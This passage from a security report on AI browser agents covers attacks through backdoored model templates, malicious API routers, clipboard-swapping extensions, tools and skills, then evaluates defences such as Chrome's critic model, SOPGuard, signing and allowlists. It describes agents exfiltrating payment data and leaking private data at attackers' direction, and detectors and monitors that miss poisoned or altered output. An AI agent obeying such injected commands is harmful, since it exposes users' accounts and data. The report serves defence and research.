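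4. The model told the agent to run a piece of JavaScript, which sent the card details, name, email address and shipping address to the attacker's server.
5. The agent filled in the form, completed the purchase and reported success.

This happened in all four runs that reached the checkout, and the agent behaved normally in the other three. Seven runs are too few for a reliable success rate, but the demonstration is important because it used an unmodified web agent and an ordinary task. Almost any checkout page contains the trigger, so the shop did not have to be malicious.

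Tests on other kinds of agent give a better idea of how often the method works. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the altered template hijacked 61% of tasks with one model, 69% with another and 19% with a third. The third model often ran out of space for its reasoning or worked only on the user's task, so its lower rate doesn't mean it recognised the attack. Without the trigger, the hijack rate was below 1% for all three.

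A standard defence that marks outside content as untrusted made no measurable difference in AgentDojo. The template placed the hidden instruction where the agent developer's instructions normally go, so the defence did not treat it as outside content. In another set of tests, a stricter defence cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but left the agent unable to complete any ordinary tasks.

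Fogel and colleagues also altered the model behind OpenHands, an agent that writes software. When a developer asked it to make an application ready for release, the agent added a link to the attacker's code. That code would run in the browser of anyone who opened the application. In tests with simple questions and no agent, the altered template reduced the average accuracy of 18 models from 90% to 15%.

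The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and the site's security scans raised no warning for the one the researchers documented. They later removed the models and reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither company committed to a fix.

This attack only works against people or companies that run a downloaded model. Someone who uses Gemini in Chrome never handles the model file, so an attacker would have to get the altered copy into Google's systems.

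### An intermediary that changes the replies

People who don't run a model themselves may still not connect directly to the company that does. An API intermediary, or router, gives an agent one address through which it can reach many models. Routers are useful for managing accounts and costs, but a malicious one can change what the agent does:

1. The user or developer enters the router's address in the agent's settings.
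2. The agent sends a request to the router over an encrypted connection.
3. The router decrypts the request, chooses a provider and opens a second encrypted connection to it.
4. The provider's model returns an honest reply.
5. The router changes an action in the reply or adds another one, and the agent carries it out.

Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the router is an intended recipient and has to decrypt the messages to do its job. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the agent can't check whether the router has passed on the provider's exact reply or a substitute.

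#### Malicious routers in use

Unlike the backdoor studies, research on routers has found real attacks. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code into replies. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the code was in tool calls, the part of a reply that tells an agent what to do. Two routers tried to avoid detection, for example by attacking only under certain conditions.

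The researchers also planted login details for Amazon's cloud service as bait, and 17 routers accessed them. Another router stole cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had exposed. These were real attempts at theft, although the researchers had set themselves up as the targets. About 2% of the routers injected code, but this is weak evidence about large commercial services, because most of the routers sampled were free and came from informal sources.

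A benign router can become dangerous if it relies on somebody else's service. To study this, Liu, Shou and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys and waited for other people's traffic. The decoys processed 2 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure use. They also received 99 credentials from 440 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running without asking for approval, so a malicious operator could have sent it commands that nobody would review.

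Attackers have also compromised router software. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, in March 2026. Those versions stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, but control of the router would also have let the attacker change an agent's actions.

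#### Would an agent notice?

Fu and colleagues tested four coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode, with a router that inserted one malicious action into each session. They wrote 400 such actions and tried each in three programming tasks. The agents blocked none of the actions in any mode tested.

Some of these modes were supposed to be safer. Claude Code's planning mode tells the model to read files without changing them, but the software did not enforce this rule on an action that the router had inserted. Other modes used a second model to review each action, but the review request went through the same router, so the attacker could change the answer.

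The researchers left out Claude Code's default mode, where a person approves actions, so the result mainly concerns agents that run on their own. When the researchers sent the review directly to a provider, the review blocked 39% to 64% of the malicious actions, depending on the reviewing model and how well the attacker disguised them. A list of approved websites and software packages blocked 31% to 44% of them.

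Luo and colleagues studied a router that changes one part of a model's reply, then has the same model rewrite the surrounding text to match. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on simulated jobs in fields such as finance and healthcare. The router got the agent to do what the attacker wanted in 89% of tasks, compared with 43% for prompt injection. The researchers note that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions, while the router changes the answer after the model has given it.

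In AgentDojo, the agents completed about half of the users' tasks during the router attack, but only 11% during prompt injection. A user whose task succeeds has less reason to look for a problem. In programming tests, the router inserted security flaws into code that still passed the public tests.

Neither study used a browser agent. The method should work on one too, because a browser agent also gets its next click or web address from the model's reply. But a person watching the browser might notice a visit to an unexpected site. The damage would depend on the user's accounts and the agent's permissions.

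Luo and colleagues propose that providers sign the actions in each reply, so that software on the user's computer can reject any that a router has changed. In their tests, this stopped every altered reply. Signing would not stop a backdoored model, because the provider would sign its harmful actions as genuine output.

### EviLLM: a browser extension as the intermediary

An extension can do much the same thing as a malicious router by changing a model's answer after it reaches the browser. Ryu, Chung and colleagues built such an extension, which targets people who copy code from ChatGPT (*Beware EviLLM*, October 2026). Their work concerns human programmers using a chatbot, not a browser agent.

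The extension needed access to ChatGPT's page, the clipboard and the attacker's server. When the user asked ChatGPT for code, the extension also sent the request to the attacker's model, which wrote an insecure version. ChatGPT's answer stayed unchanged on the screen, but when the user pressed the copy button, the extension put the insecure version on the clipboard, and the user pasted that into their program.

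The researchers asked 13 people to complete two short programming tasks while the extension was running. One task involved a database of website comments and the other an encryption program. Ten participants submitted code with both planted flaws. Most participants were graduate students with security training, so the result isn't limited to beginners.

Two participants noticed something odd, but neither recognised an attack. One of them assumed that the clipboard still held somebody else's work and submitted clean code. The study was small, and its participants had less reason to be careful than someone writing software for real customers. The extension also worked only when each model returned a single piece of code in a given programming language. If there were several pieces, it left the clean code in place.

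In a second version of EviLLM, which needed no extension, the attacker changed the standing instructions in a victim's ChatGPT account. Seven of eight participants submitted code with both flaws. The researchers ran their main tests of these instructions on GPT-4o in January 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

The claim that EviLLM can introduce 13 classes of flaw somewhat overstates what the attack adds. ChatGPT wrote code with at least three of those classes of flaw in response to ordinary requests, without any interference.

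EviLLM is still relevant to agents because it shows that checking the answer on the screen may not be enough. The participants could see ChatGPT's unaltered code, but the code they used was different. If an extension changed the text that a user copied from a chatbot into an agent's task panel, the agent would receive the altered text as a genuine request. Ryu and colleagues did not test this.

### The vendor's page, tools and skills

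Someone who takes over the vendor's trusted page could send commands to many users at once, without an extension in their browsers. In Comet, those commands could once have reached the computer itself. The CAPTCHA in ShadowPrompt showed that a page's suppliers can become suppliers of the agent, even if the agent's developers never thought of them that way.

A connected tool has less direct control over the agent, because the model can ignore what the tool returns. But the model needs to use the tool's answers in its normal work. Boisvert and colleagues tested a tool that was presented as keeping records for legal compliance and that instructed the agent to send it personal details. Agents obeyed in 17% of tasks before training, and in every task after training on examples in which a stronger agent had obeyed.

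Skills can also carry an attack. Liu and colleagues found malicious skills for coding agents, and the *Systematic Survey* warns that one malicious skill in a shared collection could spread to every agent that installs skills automatically. Developers often use a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to check that a package is the one they expected. A hash can reveal a later change to the package, but not instructions that were harmful from the start.

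### Has a browser shipped a compromised model?

None of these studies identifies a browser or agent extension that shipped with a backdoored model. This is only weak evidence that no such product exists, because the researchers built their own backdoors and did not inspect commercial products. A backdoor with a rare trigger might also go unnoticed for a long time.

The known cases of harm came from malicious routers and compromised software, which are easier for attackers to use than a backdoored model. A router's operator can decide what to steal after seeing the traffic, but someone who poisons a model must choose the trigger and the action in advance, then wait for a developer to use the model.

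### How well does backdoor detection work?

The methods researchers have tried on web agents work poorly. A developer could look for poisoned examples before training, so Boisvert and colleagues ran theirs through four models designed to detect harmful content. The models caught between 0.1% and 7.5% of the directly poisoned web examples. AprielGuard, one of the better ones, caught 3.2% and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the clean examples. At those rates, it would catch about 14 of 454 poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 280 clean ones.

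AprielGuard did much better when the poisoned examples contained an obvious prompt injection, catching 69% of them with no false alarms, but it missed more than 370 of the 1,242. In the other experiment, the attack first had some effect at 225 poisoned examples. That experiment used a different trigger, though, so the examples AprielGuard missed might not have been enough for the attack to work.

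Developers can also look for a backdoor after training. Watch the Weights compares a model's weights before and after additional training, then looks for unusual activity in the directions that changed most. It detected every attack on the web agent but also flagged every harmless task, so its warnings were useless. The researchers attribute this to the data they used to teach the method what normal activity looks like. Better data might help, but a developer who downloads a suspicious model may not have data that closely matches the tasks the agent will perform.

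Monitoring the agent while it runs was no better. One tool reduced the success rate of the attack that began with poisoned websites from 92% to 85%, and another did not reduce it. These tools look for content or actions that seem dangerous in themselves, but sending data to a server can be a legitimate part of a task.

Altered replies from a router are also difficult to recognise. Luo and colleagues used a statistical test to check whether a set of replies could have come from the expected model. It flagged 54% of the attacks in which the router used the same model to rewrite the text.

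Altered chat templates are easier to detect because they are readable text. A company can compare the template in a downloaded file with the original developer's version and investigate any difference. The main difficulty is that many companies change templates for good reasons. An automatic scanner could look for suspicious combinations, such as code that searches the user's message for a phrase and then adds an instruction. Fogel and colleagues say that such a scan would have caught the altered models in both of their agent demonstrations, but an attacker who expected it could disguise the code. Downloading the model and its template from the original developer avoids much of this risk, but does not protect against a backdoor in the developer's own weights.

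## Defences and what each one stops

What a defence can stop depends on whether it acts in the browser, the model, the supply chain or the settings that companies and users choose. For example, a filter that recognises hidden instructions in web pages can't stop an extension from typing into an agent's chat box, and a list of approved extensions can't protect against a compromised model.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, also distinguishes fixed rules from controls that work only most of the time. A fixed rule might limit which files an agent can open, whereas a model trained to spot attacks will miss some of them. The group advises developers not to rely on detection alone, and to enforce fixed limits outside the agent's reasoning so that they still apply if malicious text misleads the model.

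### Keeping other extensions away from the agent

Chrome already keeps extensions out of its settings pages, and a browser can protect an AI panel in the same way. The protection has to cover network traffic as well as scripts, because the extension that Unit 42 tested got into the Gemini panel by changing traffic. This defence works however the model behaves. Users lose little, although translation tools, ad blockers and other extensions won't work inside the panel.

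Trusted pages that people open in ordinary tabs are harder to protect. Many users want extensions to work on claude.ai, for example to save prompts, and the site can't block them itself because browsers give extensions more power than the pages they run on. Chrome lets a company's administrators bar extensions from chosen websites. A company that did this for claude.ai would block the scripts used in ClaudeBleed and ThisBash on the computers it manages, but not in an employee's browser at home.

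A vendor could instead stop its agent from taking commands from any website, but users could then no longer start tasks from the web.

Another option is to give the agent its own browser. Anthropic offers one inside Claude Desktop, which Claude can use for Cowork tasks instead of the user's Chrome. The user's Chrome extensions presumably don't run there, so they can't change the pages Claude reads or the labels on its buttons. But people can also use this browser through Cowork on the web while the desktop application is online, so an extension on claude.ai might still be able to write the request Claude receives.

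### Authenticating the sender

An agent with sender authentication accepts a command only after verifying who sent it. The protection this gives depends on what evidence the agent requires.

The address that the browser attaches to a message is the weakest useful evidence of where it came from. Checking it would have exposed the forged messages that Lee and colleagues sent, but not an extension whose script runs on the trusted page.

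The signed requests LayerX recommends have a similar weakness when one end is a web page that extensions can change. Signing works better between two programs that attackers can't enter, such as an agent's panel and its background script.

Requiring evidence that a person is present is a stronger defence. The operating system can request a fingerprint or a passkey in a window that no web page controls, and a script can't supply either. This would stop an extension that acts while the user is away. But it doesn't show what the user meant to authorise. Someone who has just asked Claude for something may unknowingly confirm a different request.

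When a task arrives from a website, the agent's panel could display the task's full text and wait for the user to start it. A script on claude.ai can't press a button in the panel, and a user who asked for a restaurant booking might notice a request to forward their email. This would add a click to each task, and it doesn't suit scheduled tasks or tasks sent from a phone, because nobody is at the computer to confirm them. Users would have to confirm phone tasks on the phone.

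The Frontier Model Forum lists identity among the unsolved problems of agent security. Today's sign-in standards were designed for predictable software and a single authenticated party, but an agent may be acting on text from several people at once. Authenticating the sender also doesn't help when the request is genuine but the problem lies elsewhere, such as in hidden text on a page or a compromised model.

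### Tying each approval to one action

LayerX's suggestion of single-use approvals, each tied to one action, is brief, but a full design might work like this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. Ordinary software, not the model, collects the details: the account, the recipient, the complete text and any attachments.
3. The browser displays them in a window that no page or extension can change or click.
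4. The user approves, and the software creates a token for exactly those details, which expires after a short time.
5. The part of the agent that sends the email compares the token with the email just before sending it. If anything has changed, the user has to approve it again.

This defence would have stopped both the repeated messages of agreement in ClaudeBleed and the automatic clicks in ThisBash. It could also limit what a hostile model or router can do, because the user would see the action itself rather than the model's description of it.

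The difficult step is collecting the details. An agent that operates a website by clicking may know only which button it is about to press, and the button's label comes from a page that an attacker may have altered. The browser could inspect the resulting request, but every website formats its requests differently. Collecting the details is much easier if the agent sends email through a dedicated tool with separate fields for the recipient and the text.

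In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) argues for specialised tools of this kind, with safety limits enforced in code instead of left to a model's judgement. Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to someone's bank, email and company systems. Vardanyan draws on about a year of operating a browser agent, but also founded the company behind it. A specialised agent would be safer because it could do less, but it would also lose some of a general-purpose agent's usefulness.

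#### What current products ask the user to approve

Anthropic's approvals have some of these properties, since users can approve one action at a time. Anthropic's permissions guide also lists actions that are prohibited whatever the user has allowed, including purchases, financial trades and permanent deletions.

A prohibition that the model must enforce works only if the model recognises the prohibited action. The fake review that Choi and colleagues wrote led Claude in Chrome to treat a "Buy Now" button as a way to read more text, so it would not have applied a rule against purchases. A fixed rule in the browser would need some other way to recognise a purchase.

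LayerX proposed a more specific question after discovering another trick, BioShocking, which got AI browsers to leak passwords. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* gives the wording: "I'm about to copy data from your GitHub repository. Continue?" This identifies the account the agent is reading, but it would help more if it also included where the data was going. OpenAI fixed the flaw in ChatGPT Atlas, while Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. Anthropic tried to patch its extension, but LayerX says the patch didn't hold.

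The Frontier Model Forum warns that when agents ask for approval often, people may ignore the requests or click through them, which creates only an "illusion of oversight". Agents should therefore ask only before actions that are hard to undo or that send data to a new recipient.

### Chrome's security design for agents

Google published its design for agents in Chrome on 8 December 2025. Parker describes several layers, most of them aimed at prompt injection.

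Gemini's planning model has to read web pages, so a page can influence it. Google added a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action the planner proposes. The critic receives a description of the action but not the content of the page, so text on the page can't influence it directly. If an action doesn't serve the user's goal, the critic rejects it and the planner has to propose another.

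Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. In the full design, the agent can only read on some sites, while on others it can also click and type. Someone who wants the ingredients for a recipe might need the agent to read a cooking site and fill a cart at a grocery site, but not to open their email. A separate function decides which sites are relevant, again without seeing untrusted pages. The planner doesn't receive advertisements or other embedded content from unrelated sites. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

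Some of the layers are fixed rules. Chrome lets the model open only web addresses that are already publicly known, because the model could otherwise leak a secret by writing it into an address. The agent asks the user before opening listed sensitive sites, such as those of banks and medical services, and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before making payments or sending messages, but this depends on recognising the action.

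Parker's account doesn't discuss malicious extensions, although Unit 42 had reported the Gemini panel flaw to Google more than six weeks earlier. In that attack, the extension's code called the browser's functions directly, so the critic had no proposed action to review. Limits on websites don't apply to the camera or to files on the disk.

If an extension forged a request to Gemini instead, the critic would approve any action that matched the request. The limit on sites would also be weak, because a forged request to summarise the user's email makes the email site relevant to the task. The rule about web addresses would work better because it doesn't depend on who wrote the request. It would have blocked the method Lee and colleagues used to get an unpublished paper out of BrowserOS, in which the agent opened an address that contained the summary. The attacker could still ask the agent to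 email the text, and the request for confirmation before sending would then be the last defence.

Google's announcement gives no attack success rates. Notebookcheck reported that Zenity Labs took over Gemini in Chrome with ordinary content in August 2026, which suggests that the layers don't stop every prompt injection, at least in the configuration Zenity attacked. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for showing serious breaches of the design.

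More people now depend on the design. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* at one point described auto browse, Chrome's agent feature, as unavailable to users with company-managed browsers. Google Cloud has since announced it for eligible business users in the United States, with a pause for tasks such as making a purchase or sending an email. Administrators can turn it off, or allow or block it on particular sites.

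### SOPGuard and the movement of data between sites

Wang and colleagues took up the narrower problem of stopping an agent from carrying private data from one website to another. In June 2026 they published SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents do this, and SOPGuard, a defence they built into BrowserOS.

In a typical SOPBench test, the user asks the agent to do something with private data on one site, such as an insurance portal. The user then asks it to do an ordinary task on another site, such as replying to a Reddit post, where the attacker has left instructions to reveal the data. The benchmark combines ten kinds of private site with five kinds of site where data could leak, and most of the pages are imitations. A test counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

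The researchers tested five agents with six language models, and all five agents leaked data. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked data in 3% of runs for one combination of sites and in every run for several others. The worst results came from imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole page. ChatGPT Atlas leaked data to these forms in 29 of 30 runs. The figures for Atlas and Comet are less precise than the others because the researchers had to operate these two agents by hand and did only three runs per combination.

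Agents also moved data without any attack, but only when the private page appeared in a frame inside the other site's page and the user asked for a summary of everything on the page. In that case, BrowserOS copied private data every time. It never did so when it visited the two sites separately with no attacker involved. Banks and email services usually forbid other sites from framing their pages, so the rate should be much lower in practice.

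#### How SOPGuard works

SOPGuard keeps track of where the agent's information came from:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the model produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the model which labelled items it used. The result receives their labels.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
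4. If they differ, SOPGuard pauses the agent and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

SOPGuard's labels were much more accurate than those of a simpler system that would attach the label of every site the agent had visited to everything it wrote. The simpler system would raise an alarm whenever someone used two unrelated sites in one session. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the overlap between SOPGuard's labels and the correct ones was at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match, even when the data came from 10 origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse, so the method may not suit weak models.

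In SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero. The table shows its effect on ordinary work with GPT-5.4.

| Test | Score without SOPGuard | Score with SOPGuard | Average time without | Average time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 32.8% | 32.4% | 132 seconds | 135 seconds |
| WebArena-Infinity Hard | 22.0% | 21.2% | 55 seconds | 57 seconds |
| REAL | 15.6% | 16.7% | 62 seconds | 63 seconds |
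| SOPBench's harmless tasks | 100% | 100% | 34 seconds | 36 seconds |

SOPGuard increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79% across all the models and had no statistically detectable effect on the scores. It also makes extra requests to the model, which cost money. The number of questions it asks probably matters more to users. For example, someone who asks for an email summarising a news article is moving text between origins on purpose, but SOPGuard would still ask them to confirm it.

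Wang and colleagues also tried attacks designed to fool the labelling. Handwritten attacks had almost no effect, and automatically refined ones succeeded slightly more often but needed many more attempts. They accept that a better attack may be possible.

#### Does it stop malicious extensions?

The attacker in both SOPBench and SOPGuard is someone who owns a web page or posts on one, and neither addresses malicious extensions. An extension that rewrites a page the agent visits has much the same power as the page's owner, so SOPGuard should help against it, but the researchers didn't test this.

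SOPGuard would catch some forged requests from an extension that writes as the user, but miss others. If a request told the agent to copy a private email into a web form, the labels would differ and the user would see a warning. If it told the agent to summarise the user's emails and send the summary from the same Gmail account, there would be no warning, because the text would never leave Gmail's origin. BragJack and ClaudeBleed both demonstrated attacks of this kind. SOPGuard would also miss a request to share a file by clicking a button, which involves no typed text, and commands run on the computer, which are outside its scope.

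### Why training and filters do little against a forged request

Developers have focused much of their effort on training models to treat what they read as untrusted. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time against its configuration with Claude Opus 4.8, in an internal test that combined techniques known to be effective. That is a good result against prompt injection, but it doesn't measure protection against an attacker who controls the channel that carries the user's own instructions.

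The same training may help such an attacker. Google steers Gemini to strongly prefer the user's instructions over anything on a page, and other developers train their models to follow a similar order of priority. This protects users when they write the request themselves, but when an extension writes it, the model gives the attacker's words the highest priority.

A popular rule of thumb has the same gap. Under this rule, an agent is most dangerous when it can reach private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, so developers should remove at least one of these abilities. An agent that never reads untrusted content is much safer from prompt injection, but a malicious extension can still use a forged request to steal private data if the agent can reach the data and send it out. A developer who is worried about malicious extensions therefore has to restrict either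 the agent's access to private data or its communication with the outside world.

The safety check in Anthropic's automatic approval mode may catch some forged requests that send data out, but it can't block every email to an unfamiliar address because people routinely send those.

Filters make mistakes even at the job they are designed for. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on pages with and without hidden instructions. One detector, WARD, missed at most 2% of the malicious pages but flagged 26% to 47% of the clean ones, depending on the site. A user whose agent stops at a third of harmless pages is likely to turn the filter off. Another detector, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the malicious pages.

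### Defences in the supply chain

#### Review and protected publishing

Store review is the only check that every public extension has to pass, and it keeps out some malicious ones. But it missed the malicious versions of Cyberhaven's and Trust Wallet's extensions. Stores could review the riskiest updates more closely, such as the first one after a sale, and tell users when an extension has a new owner. Closer review would also delay urgent fixes, though.

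Protected publishing makes it harder for an outsider to release an update in the developer's name. Google lets developers require every upload to be signed with a private key that they keep. This would probably have stopped the Cyberhaven attacker, who had permission to publish but no access to the company's other secrets. It might not have stopped the Trust Wallet attacker, who stole several secrets, unless the company had stored the signing key separately. Signing does not protect against a developer who turns malicious or sells the extension along with its key.

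#### Remote code and staged updates

Some attackers break Google's ban on downloaded code, as happened with QuickLens, but an attacker who commands an agent may not need to, because agents take instructions in ordinary sentences. An extension that downloads sentences and puts them into a chat box looks like a tool for managing prompts. A reviewer could find nothing wrong with its code and still not know what instructions it would later give an agent.

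In a staged update, the store sends a new version to a small share of users before sending it to everyone. In the hypothetical example of the shopping extension with 300,000 users, a malicious update reached 240,000 of them. If the store had limited the update to 5% of users for the first two days, and someone had noticed the problem in that time, the update would have reached 15,000 people. At the earlier guess that 0.5% of them run a vulnerable agent, 75 people would have been exposed instead of 1,200.

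Google's store already lets developers of larger extensions release updates in stages, but an attacker with publishing access could presumably release an update to everyone at once. The store would therefore have to make staged releases compulsory. Attackers could also program the malicious code to wait until the update had reached everyone.

Slower updates would hurt users when the new version fixes a security flaw. Many AI browsers already run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, according to *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) by the security research company Trail of Bits. An attacker could combine prompt injection with one of the unfixed bugs to take over the whole browser. Stores would therefore need a fast route for urgent fixes, which attackers would also try to use.

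#### Checking where a model came from

People who run a downloaded model can get it from the original developer and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the published one. The signed replies that Luo and colleagues propose serve a similar purpose for models on a server.

These checks confirm who made a model but not whether it is safe. Users of Claude in Chrome or Gemini in Chrome have no model file to check, so they have to trust the vendor.

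Some developers keep directories of approved tools for agents, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests testing any unlisted tool in an isolated environment before giving it real data. A directory has the same weakness as an extension store if a tool can change after it is approved.

### What companies can control

A company can allow only the extensions it has approved. This is the strongest defence most organisations have against hijacking by another extension, because it keeps unapproved extensions out. Most AI browsers are built on Chromium, so it works across much of the market. According to Perplexity, administrators can apply their existing Chrome policies to Comet, including the lists of allowed and blocked extensions.

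An allowlist can't stop an approved extension from turning malicious. Cyberhaven's extension was a security product that companies had deliberately installed, so it would have been on many allowlists. The list also doesn't cover an employee's home browser. Someone has to review each request for a new extension, and employees lose tools they like.

Administrators can also restrict the agent itself. The Claude extension is on by default for most business customers, but Anthropic lets administrators turn it off, limit Claude to a list of approved sites, or block particular sites. Anthropic recommends starting with a few employees and a short list of approved sites. The list limits the damage from any kind of hijacking because it applies whoever wrote the request. But if the company's email is on the list, an attacker can still use Claude to read it.

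Another policy limits the extension to the company's own Claude organisation. Employees then can't use it with a personal account, where the company's restrictions wouldn't apply. Claude Desktop would need a separate rule.

In its article on the Gemini flaw, Unit 42 recommends Palo Alto Networks' browser as protection against this kind of attack. The browser may be useful, but buyers should ask for independent tests because the company that sells it also found the flaw.

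### What users can do

Anthropic recommends using Claude in Chrome in a separate browser profile that has no access to sensitive accounts. Each profile has its own logins, so a hijacked agent can't get into a bank account that the user has signed in to in another profile. Each profile also has its own extensions, unless browser sync copies them across. A profile that contains only the agent therefore keeps malicious extensions away from it, as well as limiting the damage if it is hijacked.

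Using a new profile works only if the user also keeps the trusted page there. If they are also signed in to claude.ai in their everyday profile, an extension there might still be able to send commands through the account.

Some agents offer a signed-out mode, in which they browse without the user's logins. An attacker who hijacks the agent can then steal little from websites, although the agent may still be able to read local files if the product allows it. A signed-out agent can still compare prices, but it can't do tasks that need a login, such as answering an email.

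Anthropic also advises people not to use Claude in Chrome for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive data. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the product's sample tasks, which included reading the user's Gmail and updating a sales database. The advice also offers less protection than it seems to, because a forged request can make Claude open a user's medical records even if the user never asks it to, as long as the browser is signed in. Signing out of a sensitive site is therefore safer than only avoiding it.

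Manual approval is most valuable for messages, payments, downloads and changes to who can see a file. A password manager can also help. With 1Password's tool for Claude on the Mac, the password manager fills in the login, so the password never enters the conversation. The agent can still use the account once it is signed in.

Users can also remove extensions they no longer need, particularly any with access to every website or to an AI company's site. This leaves fewer extensions that an attacker could take over by stealing the developer's account or buying the extension.

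### Matching defences to attacks

In the table, "partly" means a defence stops some versions of an attack or limits the damage. The ratings assume the vendor has built the defence correctly. Most are judgements based on how the attacks work, because researchers have tested few of these defences against malicious extensions.

| Defence | Prompt injection in a web page | Forged message from a hijacked page | Another extension commanding the agent | Compromised model or router |
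|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barring extensions from panels and trusted pages | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Authenticating the sender outside the page | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| One-time approval of a specific action | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Fixed limits on sites and web addresses | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| SOPGuard | Mostly, for data moving between sites | Partly | Partly | Partly |
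| Model training, filters and alignment checks | Mostly, in vendors' tests | Little | Little | Little |
| Store review, protected publishing and staged updates | No | No | Partly | No |
| Model provenance checks and signed replies | No | No | No | Partly |
| Extension allowlist | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Separate profile without sensitive accounts | Partly | Partly | Mostly, if it has no other extensions | Partly |
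| Signed-out session | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
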